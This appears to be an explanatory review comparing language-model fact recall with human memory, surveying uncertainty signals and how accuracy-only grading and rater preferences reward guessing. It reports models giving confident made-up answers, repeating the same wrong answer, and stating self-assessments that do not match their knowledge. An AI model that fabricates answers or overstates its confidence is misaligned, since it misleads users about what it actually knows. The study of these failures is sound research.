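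People's ratings of difficulty are a poorer guide to what models get wrong than people's actual scores. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty estimated from models' own successes and failures with measures based on human judgments, such as the depth of thought a question requires. In most datasets the two had little or no positive correlation. Some evidence suggests that larger models agree more with people. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), their ranking of difficult items was closer to the human one, but the items tested understanding of misleading sentences, not recall of facts.

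### Memory experiments inside a prompt

Other researchers have given models the experiments that psychologists use on people. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study a list of facts, then asked it whether each test item had been on the list. Their largest experiment paired invented objects with invented locations. Each object appeared in between 1 and 20 studied facts, a number called its fan. Half of the test items were studied pairs, and the rest were new combinations of studied objects and locations.

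As fan increased from 1 to 20, the share of new combinations that GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted as studied rose from 17% to 53%, and the share of studied pairs it accepted rose from 97% to 99%. The overall drop in accuracy looks like the human fan effect, but ACT-R explains that effect by weaker activation of the studied facts, and in GPT-4.1 the evidence for studied pairs grew slightly stronger. The results fit better with theories in which an item seems familiar in proportion to its total overlap with everything on the list.

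Human studies differ on whether correct acceptances fall as fan increases. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as fan went from 1 to 4, but correct acceptances did not consistently fall. GPT-4.1 showed much the same pattern. In Wickelgren and Corbett's data, false alarms rose from 3% to 7% and correct acceptances fell from 98% to 90%. An earlier paper, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024), also reports a fan effect in models.

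Cao and colleagues tested language models for false memories with lists of related words. People who study "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing" often believe they also saw the lure "needle". GPT-4.1 showed a weak effect, accepting 11% of lures compared with 5% of other unstudied words. Two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, rejected every lure.

People who recall a list also tend to remember its beginning and end better than its middle. GPT-4.1 showed no such pattern. However, it recognised every word on the 12-word lists, so no pattern could appear there, and the pattern is weaker in people when they are tested on recognition rather than recall.

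All of these lists were in the prompt, which limits what the experiments can tell us about rare facts. A model can use every earlier token in its prompt while it answers, so it is more like a person who still has the list in front of them. It can retrieve a fact learned in training only through its parameters. A fan effect for a list in the prompt is therefore no evidence that a model has trouble with Einstein's birthday because it has learned so much else about Einstein. To test that, researchers would have to take birthdays that are equally common in the training text and compare those of people the text says little else about with those of people it covers at length.

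Having the list at hand is a large advantage. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model repeated 20 perfectly. Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget, either by telling them to imitate a person with limited memory or by letting them keep only four short notes.

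This brought some scores closer to human ones, but the mistakes remained different. When models imitated a person, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically changed a digit or two in the middle of the sequence. When they had only their notes to rely on, they often cut the sequence short. So a model and a person can get the same score on a memory test but forget different things.

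### Where human memory should mislead

People learn from much more than text, which helps explain why they know words like "ladle" better than word counts suggest. A model trained only on text should therefore do worse than people on things they often see or hear but seldom write about, and better on obscure subjects that reference works cover in detail. The French results are broadly consistent with this, with high scores in history and geography and low ones in music and films. They aren't a clean test, because people also write a great deal about films.

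Time also affects recall differently in people and models. People gradually forget a fact after they last encounter it, but a released model's parameters stay fixed unless its developers train it again, so it recalls a fact as easily a year after release as on the first day. Models do forget during training as they learn from other text, but this depends on the order of the training documents rather than on elapsed time. A person should recall last month's news more easily than similar news from ten years ago, but a model may recall it less well because fewer documents about it existed when training ended. Mosolova and Seddah found that models did best on historical and timeless questions and worse on recent periods, especially from 2000 onwards. They suggest that older facts recur in encyclopaedias and teaching materials.

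In the transmission-deficit theory, the links between words and their sounds weaken with age. A text model does not age and has no such links. The closest thing it has to a word's form is the sequence of tokens that spells it. A hint should therefore help a model to the extent that it shares tokens, or letters the model can use, with the answer, and not because it sounds similar. Some of a model's errors should then depend on how the tokeniser splits a name, which nobody could predict by studying people.

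### A test that holds frequency fixed

Human and model errors should overlap somewhat even if exposure is all they have in common. Suppose people do well on 100 questions, 80 of them about frequent facts and 20 about rare ones, and badly on another 100, 20 about frequent facts and 80 about rare ones. A model gets 80% of the frequent facts right and 30% of the rare ones, regardless of how hard people find them. Its accuracy is then 70% on the questions people find easy and 40% on those they find hard. A researcher who compared only those two figures could easily conclude that the model shares human difficulties, although frequency explains the whole gap.

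The decisive test is to compare questions whose facts are equally frequent in the training text. With an open model, researchers can count the passages that link each subject to its answer and those that support competing answers. They would then ask people the same questions, without multiple-choice options or a buzzer. Suppose two facts each appear in 200 passages, but 80% of people know one and only 20% know the other. If the model does equally well on both kinds of fact across many such pairs, exposure explains the overlap. If it does better on the facts more people know, human difficulty helps predict the model's errors even after accounting for frequency. Researchers could then test which human variables improve the prediction, such as how early people learn a word, how concrete it is, or whether it is a proper name.

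Errors in the count could produce a false positive, because many of the counted passages may not state the fact. If two facts each have a count of 200, but 150 passages state the first and only 20 state the second, people are likely to know the first fact better simply because more people have written about it clearly. Human scores would then predict the model's errors because they reflect the number of useful passages better than the count does.

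Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching people and a model the same invented facts, with the same wording and number of exposures, and checking whether both miss the same items. Smith and colleagues also call for controlled training experiments, because they can't use their own data to separate the effect of exposure from everything else that differs between topics.

No published study appears to have fully tested whether people and models miss the same facts, but research on vocabulary comes close. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) explains that psychologists define the age at which children acquire a word as the age when half of them say it, and estimate it from parents' reports. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compared these ages with the points in training at which models learned the same words. Frequency was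 consistently the best predictor for models, but on its own it was a notably weak predictor for children. Concreteness was among the best predictors for both, but children tend to learn concrete words earlier, while the models did better with abstract ones.

This result counts against treating human difficulty as a general guide to what models find difficult. A variable like concreteness can predict what a model learns and still have the opposite effect in people. However, the people in this comparison are children just starting to speak, and learning to use a word is different from learning a fact such as who directed a film.

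### How useful is the comparison?

The best argument for using human memory as a guide is that it has led to good experiments. Xia and colleagues, for example, took their first-letter test from tip-of-the-tongue research without adopting its theory. Calderon and colleagues compare thinking in models to the deliberate effort people make when they search for a name, without claiming that the processes are alike. They suggest that a gap between storage and recall may arise in any system that stores information under one set of conditions and has to recall it under another. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it could be true even if models and people miss different items.

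The comparison is much less reliable for deciding which answers to trust. Teachers can usually assume that a student who solves the hardest problems in a book can also solve the easy ones. Sugiura and colleagues warn that most users expect a model to be better than people, and these users may assume the same of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the Dutch puzzles that none of the three people solved, but it missed about 5% of those that all three had solved. Human difficulty and frequency both give some information about a model's errors, but a user can't tell from either whether a particular answer is right.

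## Can a model's uncertainty be read from its internal signals?

Frequency and human difficulty are facts about a question, so they give the same warning whichever model answers it. A signal taken from the model while it works on the question could be more specific. Human memory seems to offer a reason to expect one, in an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- Models fail to recall facts in much the same way as people do.
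- People can often sense that they have failed to recall something they know.
- Therefore, models carry a readable sign of their own recall failures.

The claim about shared failures is only roughly true, since people and models both do worse on rare items but often miss different ones. The claim about people is more accurate, although a feeling of knowing is far from perfectly reliable. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both claims were entirely true, because failing to recall a fact and noticing the failure are different processes. Steyvers and Peters explain that psychologists usually attribute human confidence to a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental states that led to an answer. Language models may not form anything similar unless a prompt asks them to.

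Each exposure to a fact adds a right answer to the box of paper slips. The box fails the way ACT-R predicts a person will, but no part of it detects the failure.

An outsider can still read the box's uncertainty by drawing 20 slips, putting each one back before drawing the next. If the ten wrong answers the box starts with are all different, the draws will give a mixture of answers after one exposure and mostly the same answer after 100. Uncertainty can therefore be read from a system that cannot report it. Steyvers and Peters mention a similar case in animals. Rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a choice, so researchers can measure their confidence even though rats cannot describe it.

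### Four ways to compute uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If a model is about to write the month of someone's birthday and gives all 12 months the same probability, H is ln 12, or 2.48. If it gives March 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other months, H is 0.56. Token entropy is H for the next token's probabilities, which the model computes anyway.

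Researchers can also have a model answer the same question 20 times and apply the formula to the share of attempts that produced each answer. The entropy is 0 if all 20 answers are identical and ln 20, or about 3.0, if they are all different. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel with Koriat's 2012 proposal that people's confidence depends on how consistent the candidate answers that come to mind are.

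P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when a researcher asks whether its own answer is true.

A probe starts from the activations. In its simplest form it computes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits on questions whose results are already known. A probe can pick up anything in the activations that happens to differ between right and wrong answers, which makes it powerful but hard to interpret. The other three methods need no training examples.

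Most commercial services don't show users the token probabilities that P(True) requires, as Xia and colleagues note, and a probe needs access to the network itself. A user of a closed model can often only ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers.

### Uncertainty at the first token

Sok and colleagues measured token entropy at each position in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. Some drop is inevitable, because the start of a name leaves few ways to finish it. Entropy at the first token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse.

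Across the 16 models tested, first-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.63 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.83 for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models didn't always give a better signal. Qwen2.5's AUROC was 0.80 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.75 with 72 billion. Even at 0.83, a random wrong answer looks more certain than a random right one about one time in six.

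Those figures pool three sets of questions, so part of first-token entropy's success could come from separating an easy set from harder ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 40% and 47% in the other two sets. If the sets were equally large, someone who knew only whether each question came from TriviaQA could reach an AUROC of about 0.65. First-token entropy reached 0.81 for this model, so it must carry more information than that.

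First-token entropy can also be high merely because a model gives similar probabilities to "14 March" and "March 14th". Entropy over sampled answers avoids this problem if the researcher counts the two as the same answer.

### Computed signals and stated confidence

Xia and colleagues compared several signals on the words from their naming test. The table shows how well each signal separated words the model failed to name from words it named, given as the range of AUROCs across four models, each tested in English and Chinese.

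| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy over 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probe on activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it could recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 that the model writes | 0.50–0.59 |

All four computed signals beat chance in every case, while the written rating stayed close to chance. The models' ratings took only 3 to 19 distinct values, compared with at least 440 for P(True), even though they were prompted to use the whole range and avoid round numbers. This coarseness doesn't by itself explain the result, because a signal with only two values has an AUROC of 0.8 if it is high for 80% of right answers and low for 80% of wrong ones.

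It is fairer to compare the model's rating with the probability of "yes" than with P(True) or sampled entropy. The rating and the probability of "yes" both concern recognition and come before the model tries to name the word, whereas P(True) assesses an existing answer and sampled entropy uses 20 answers. The ranges for the rating and the probability of "yes" overlap, so reading a probability has a smaller advantage over asking for a number than the top and bottom rows of the table suggest.

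It is also unclear whether the ratings refer to naming a word or recognising it. The models recognise most of the words they fail to name, so accurate predictions of recognition would give those words high ratings too. But the ratings did not predict recognition either. Among the words the models failed to name, the ratings separated recognised from unrecognised words with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

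Xia and colleagues then let the models report a tip-of-the-tongue state after rejecting their first answer. The odds ratio comparing reports for recognised and unrecognised words was 1.06, where 1 means that the models were equally likely to report the state for either kind. If they reported it for 60% of recognised words, for example, they would report it for about 59% of unrecognised ones. The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.50. At the upper end, those rates would be 60% and 50%, so the models may still have a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart.

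How often a model reported a tip-of-the-tongue state depended heavily on its family and on the wording of the request. In a wider set of 14 models asked about the English words in new conversations, Mistral-7B reported the state 1,468 times and Gemma 3 27B only four times. The number of words that a model failed to name but could recognise varied far less, from 132 to 521. Llama 3.1 70B reported the state ten times in new conversations, but when the researchers asked after rejecting its answer, it did so for 78% of the English words it had failed to name but could recognise.

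Stated confidence isn't always this poor. Steyvers and Peters describe studies that consistently find token probabilities better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they also cite a 2024 comparison in which models' and people's confidence ratings were about equally informative. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed the wider literature on metacognition, report the same disagreement. Stated confidence may be especially poor when the task is naming obscure words.

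### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a sign of failure without showing whether the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal that affects what the model writes. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a model's activations as the sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. Training penalises the number of active features, which encourages each one to respond to a single recognisable thing.

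The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They looked for features that responded to only one of the two groups. They scored each feature by its worst result across the four kinds of name, to find features that worked for all of them.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best feature for known names responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the best one for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature also tends to respond to songs released after the model's training ended, which suggests that it detects more than odd spelling.

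Ferrando and colleagues tested what these features do by adding them to the activations of the chat version of the model, a procedure called steering. When they added the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

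The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the experiment shows that the features can affect the model's behavior, but not how much they normally do. The team also tried the opposite intervention, changing the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown-name feature. The model then declined to answer far less often, which suggests that the feature normally contributes to refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

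The features had much less influence on the model's reports about itself. Ferrando and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this answer only slightly. The self-report was wrong even though the network contained a good signal that the name was unfamiliar, and that signal affected whether the model answered questions about the name.

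Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by tracing how the model's features influence one another. One group of features, active by default, makes the model say that it doesn't have enough information. A feature for known names suppresses this group, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the feature for known answers, the model consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

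### Familiar name, missing fact

The same error can happen without any intervention. Anthropic found that the feature for known names can activate for a name the model has encountered but has no other information about. This switches off the default refusal, and the model gives a made-up answer.

This looks much like the false feeling of knowing that people can get from a question containing a familiar name, such as one about the birthday of Einstein's mother. A language model that checks whether it recognizes the name, rather than whether it has the fact, should go wrong on the same kind of question.

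The comparison with human memory is more useful here than for predicting which facts models miss, because it suggests where to look for false confidence. The evidence from models is also more direct in one way, because the Batkin experiment changed only the internal signal and kept the question and the model's stored facts the same. In their arithmetic experiments, Reder and Ritter had to change the question to make it more familiar.

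The two processes are similar in what they do, not in how they work. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other parts of the network may check for the fact itself.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a check in activations at the end of the question, where information about both the name and the requested fact could be available. They left out questions the model declined to answer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It seems to represent that something is unknown in general, which could include a fact the model can't supply.

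### Is the signal about the model or the question?

Models make more errors about rare names, so any signal that responds to rare names will predict errors. Xia and colleagues tested for this effect with a simple formula that used only a word's frequency, its length, its number of tokens and which word list it came from. The formula's AUROC for predicting failures was about 0.60 in English and between 0.73 and 0.75 in Chinese. Without access to the models, it predicted failures better than all four Chinese probes.

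They also predicted each model's failures from how often the other five models had failed on the same word. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, higher than that of any signal computed from the model itself. They concluded that their probes mostly detect the word's difficulty, which all the models share.

Steyvers and Peters define introspection by privileged access, meaning that people can know their own thoughts in a way that others can't. A probe that does worse than five other models gives no evidence of comparable access in a language model.

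Probes, P(True) and entropy can still be useful because they can flag a doubtful answer without an answer key. Calculating how often the other models failed requires marking their answers against the right word, which a user asking the question usually doesn't know.

The probe could also contain information that a more accurate predictor lacks. A stricter test would take words that the other five models miss equally often and check whether the probe predicts which ones this model will miss. If it did, the probe would be detecting something specific to this model.

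Popularity explains a good part of the results on facts as well. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared Wikipedia page views with signals from inside two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On the more common kind of error, page views alone had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87. The probability of the answer did about as well, at 0.86 to 0.89, and the best probe reached 0.92 to 0.93. The probe therefore improved on page views, but most of its performance could be matched with public data and no access to the model.

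A probe that learns features specific to one set of questions may fail on another. When Xia and colleagues trained probes on one language and tested them on the other, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.60. The English and Chinese words came from different dictionaries, so language may not be the only cause. Either way, a probe's score on questions like those in its training set is a poor guide to how it will do on other kinds. Sampled entropy and P(True) don't have this problem because they need no training, although researchers may need to adjust the threshold for "too uncertain" for each kind of question.

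### Confident errors

If all ten wrong slips in the box carry the same answer, most of the 20 draws after a single exposure will give that answer. Language models can also repeat the same wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-72B gave the wrong word "isolationism" 21 times, the entropy of its answers was 0, the lowest possible value, so by that measure the model looked as certain as it does about any word it knows. According to Liu and colleagues, Simhi and colleagues found such high-certainty errors in every model and task they studied.

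Cheang and colleagues suspected that many confident errors come from strong associations with the subject of the question. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, although he was born in Honolulu. For an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has no such association and may produce a plausible city like Portland.

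To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the part of the network that passes information from the subject's name to the position where the answer begins, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Of 8,787 errors by Llama 3 8B, 1,406 were of this kind. The table shows how well three signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers, with the range covering the two models.

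| Signal | Errors with a weak link to the subject | Errors with a strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.92–0.93 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86–0.89 | 0.46–0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.84–0.87 | 0.48–0.52 |

When the error is strongly linked to the subject, the answer's probability and the page views do no better than guessing. The probe does a little better but misranks about a third of the pairs.

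An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. For a fixed signal, it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With 16% of Llama's errors strongly linked to the subject, answer probability would have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.80. A developer who saw only that number might think the signal was fairly reliable for every question.

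Strongly linked errors made up about 1% of Llama's mistakes about the least viewed subjects, but 29% of its mistakes about the most viewed. The signals are therefore most likely to miss an error when the question is about someone famous, which is also when users may be least suspicious.

Some of this contrast was inevitable because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as strongly linked if the subject's name influenced them at least as much as it influences a typical correct answer, so a signal that measures the name's influence was bound to have trouble telling these errors from correct answers. The sorting did not use page views or the probability of the answer, so the failure of those two measures is more informative. The team tested only two fairly small models on short factual completions, and larger models might have better signals.

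These signals may miss some errors because the model has the relevant facts but uses them badly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidate answers in Scientist QA, and separately asked them directly about one fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and one that fitted the right one. In one setting, Claude answered both direct questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors.

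Missing knowledge still raised the risk of error. The published percentages imply that Claude chose wrongly in about 40% of the items where it missed at least one of the direct questions. But even a signal that perfectly detected whether Claude could recall each fact would not have warned of most of its errors.

### Can a signal tell a missing fact from an unrecalled one?

A warning that an answer is probably wrong would be more useful if it also showed whether the model has stored the fact. More thinking might recover a stored fact, but if the fact is missing, it is better to search for it or decline to answer.

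Xia and colleagues took the words a model had failed to name and tested whether their signals could distinguish those it could recognise from those it could not. Neither entropy over sampled answers (AUROC 0.46 to 0.66) nor P(True) (0.47 to 0.61) did so reliably.

When Xia and colleagues chose the network layer for their probes using one part of the data and tested it on another, the figures were between 0.49 and 0.62, and only one of the eight was clearly above chance. Their first figures were higher, at up to 0.71, but they had tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the same words. With many layers to choose from, one will often do well by luck.

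The probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether it could recognise the word did slightly better. It separated the two kinds of failure to some extent in English, and three of its eight intervals excluded 0.5. Of all these signals, it is the closest to a human feeling of knowing, because it concerns the same judgment and comes before any attempt to recall the word.

These results can't rule out a weak signal. The English models failed to recognise only 18 to 41 words each, so the estimates are imprecise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.63. The labels are also imperfect. Given the first letter, the models recovered about half of the English words they had failed to recognise, so even an excellent signal for what a model has stored would score poorly against these labels.

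Rewording the question is another way to separate the failures. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a fact as accessible if at least one rewording gets a correct answer, without hints or changes to the model. Of the questions a model gets wrong, some stay wrong in every rewording, and others get a correct answer in a few. For the second group, the median share of correct answers across 30 wordings was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model.

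One right answer in 30 wordings is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. If each wording gave an independent 5% chance of a lucky guess, 79% of questions would get at least one right answer. Fewer than 2% would get five or more. The typical Gemma case is 17%, or about five in 30, so luck is a poor explanation for it. A model could also have stored a fact that none of the 30 wordings brings out.

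Like the recognition test and the first-letter cue, this method requires the correct answer. Without it, a researcher would see that a model's answers change with the wording, but not whether any of them is right. Xia and colleagues could not reliably do the same sorting with any signal they computed without the answer.

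## What does this mean for training models to be honest?

A developer who wants a model to say truthfully when it doesn't know something first has to decide what counts as not knowing. This is easy if the model never stored the fact, but harder if it stored the fact and fails to recall it. In the second case, "I don't know" is true of what the model can recall but false of what it has stored.

### Is a recall failure dishonest?

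Qwen2.5-72B had stored the right word, "unilateralism", but kept answering "isolationism". By Ren and colleagues' definition, this was not a lie, because the model answered consistently and the question gave no reason to mislead. People also make this kind of mistake without lying, as when someone calls an acquaintance Martin and remembers ten minutes later that his name is Marcus.

The case looks more suspicious when a probe ranks the right answer above the one the model gave. But a model that recognises an answer someone else supplies may not have been able to use the same information while writing. Ren and colleagues' pressure test provides better evidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without a reason to mislead has probably made a mistake.

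A model can understate its knowledge as well as overstate it. Careless training can teach a model to say "I don't know" even when it would have recalled the fact if asked in the ordinary way, which makes the answer false.

An honest model that can't recall a fact can think for longer, which often recovers facts that are stored, or search, which can work whether or not the fact is stored. If neither is possible, it can give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The model can also offer a guess and say that it's a guess, or abstain.

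A language model shouldn't yet say "I know this but can't recall it". People can often say so truthfully, but no signal tested so far reliably separates facts a model has stored but can't recall from facts it never stored. The model can instead say "I can't give you a reliable answer", which is true in both cases.

### Why training can reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave minimal credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they may unintentionally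 choose ones that encourage guessing.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

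p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answering pays above | Expected score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

With a penalty of 3, the model should abstain unless it can find out more. Suppose that thinking for longer would raise its chance of being right to 95% on half of such questions and lower it to 25% on the other half. Its average chance would still be 60%, but it could answer the first half, for an expected 0.80 points each, and abstain on the rest, averaging 0.40 points per question instead of zero. Thinking for longer can therefore be worthwhile just because the model can learn which answers to withhold.

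Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a method for reducing errors in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rubric, this method cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With an error penalty of 1, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

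When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. However, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Telling a model the penalty isn't enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

The experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but did not retrain any model. It shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful method, but it does not show how much of the guessing in finished models comes from those scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

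Another incentive comes from human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and reward models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. A made-up but plausible answer can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. Changing public tests would not remove this incentive.

### How often do current models guess?

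Models released in the same season differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. A model that gives 59 wrong answers and declines to answer 41 questions has a rate of 59%.

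| Model | Hallucination rate | Reported by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The firm published the first figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

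Google's earlier models guessed much more. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it failed, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a rate 38 percentage points lower for its successor. All these developers face much the same public tests, so accuracy grading can't by itself explain why one model guesses on 4% of the questions it fails and another on 59%. Developers evidently have considerable control over how often their models guess.

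A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on one version of the firm's leaderboard, at 1%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. A high rate doesn't have to mean many wrong answers, either. Claude Fable 5.1 led the same leaderboard on accuracy, with 67% right, and scored 43 on an index that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, although its index score was only a point below the best.

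Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A model that often guesses can still have a rate this low if the questions are easy. If it fails on 5% of questions and guesses on 59% of those, it gives wrong answers to only about 3% of all questions.

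The AA-Omniscience rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess. Some of those answers will come from mistaken beliefs, and others from recall failures that more thinking might have fixed.

### Teaching a model facts can worsen its judgment

Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's judgment of what it knows still matches its knowledge after fine-tuning. They asked seven models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and used the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as the judgment. They then fine-tuned the models on answers to quiz questions and repeated the test on other questions.

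Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of the judgment fell in six. The last column shows the AUROC after another round of training on the yes-or-no question.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before | After learning answers | After judgment training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
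| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

The damage was less uniform than "six of seven" suggests. The two smallest models were close to guessing from the start, and only the 3-billion-parameter model lost more than 0.05. The improvement from judgment training is more convincing because it appears in every model and is mostly larger. But this kind of training doesn't always work. In a separate experiment, two older Llama 2 models stayed at 0.500 after it.

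The models had not trained on the questions used to measure accuracy, so they can't have improved by learning those answers. Fine-tuning may have made facts they already stored easier to recall, or taught them what form an answer should take.

The paper's main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 quiz questions for five passes. The model could already answer about 68% of them, so roughly 1,600 answers were new to it. Accuracy on the 5,000 rose to 87%, but accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 67% to 55%. On those other questions, the AUROC for the model's judgment of whether it could answer fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and the model classified nearly every question as one it could answer. Three repeat runs with different settings had an average AUROC of 0.627, a smaller drop.

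This fits earlier evidence on unfamiliar facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to state answers it hasn't stored learns to answer even when it has none stored. The experiment by Fu and colleagues can't confirm this, because it mixed familiar and unfamiliar facts. Fine-tuning can also do more general damage that has little to do with unfamiliar names. In a related test, the same kind of training cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80% to 37%.

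### A remedy in three stages

Fu and colleagues propose training the facts and the judgment separately, in two small sets of added weights.

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question. Where one is wrong, a program replaces only the wrong words. If the model wrote that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was Charlotte Brontë, the program substitutes Jane Austen and leaves the rest alone. Training then adjusts the model only on the answer itself, which should disturb it less than training on text it didn't write.
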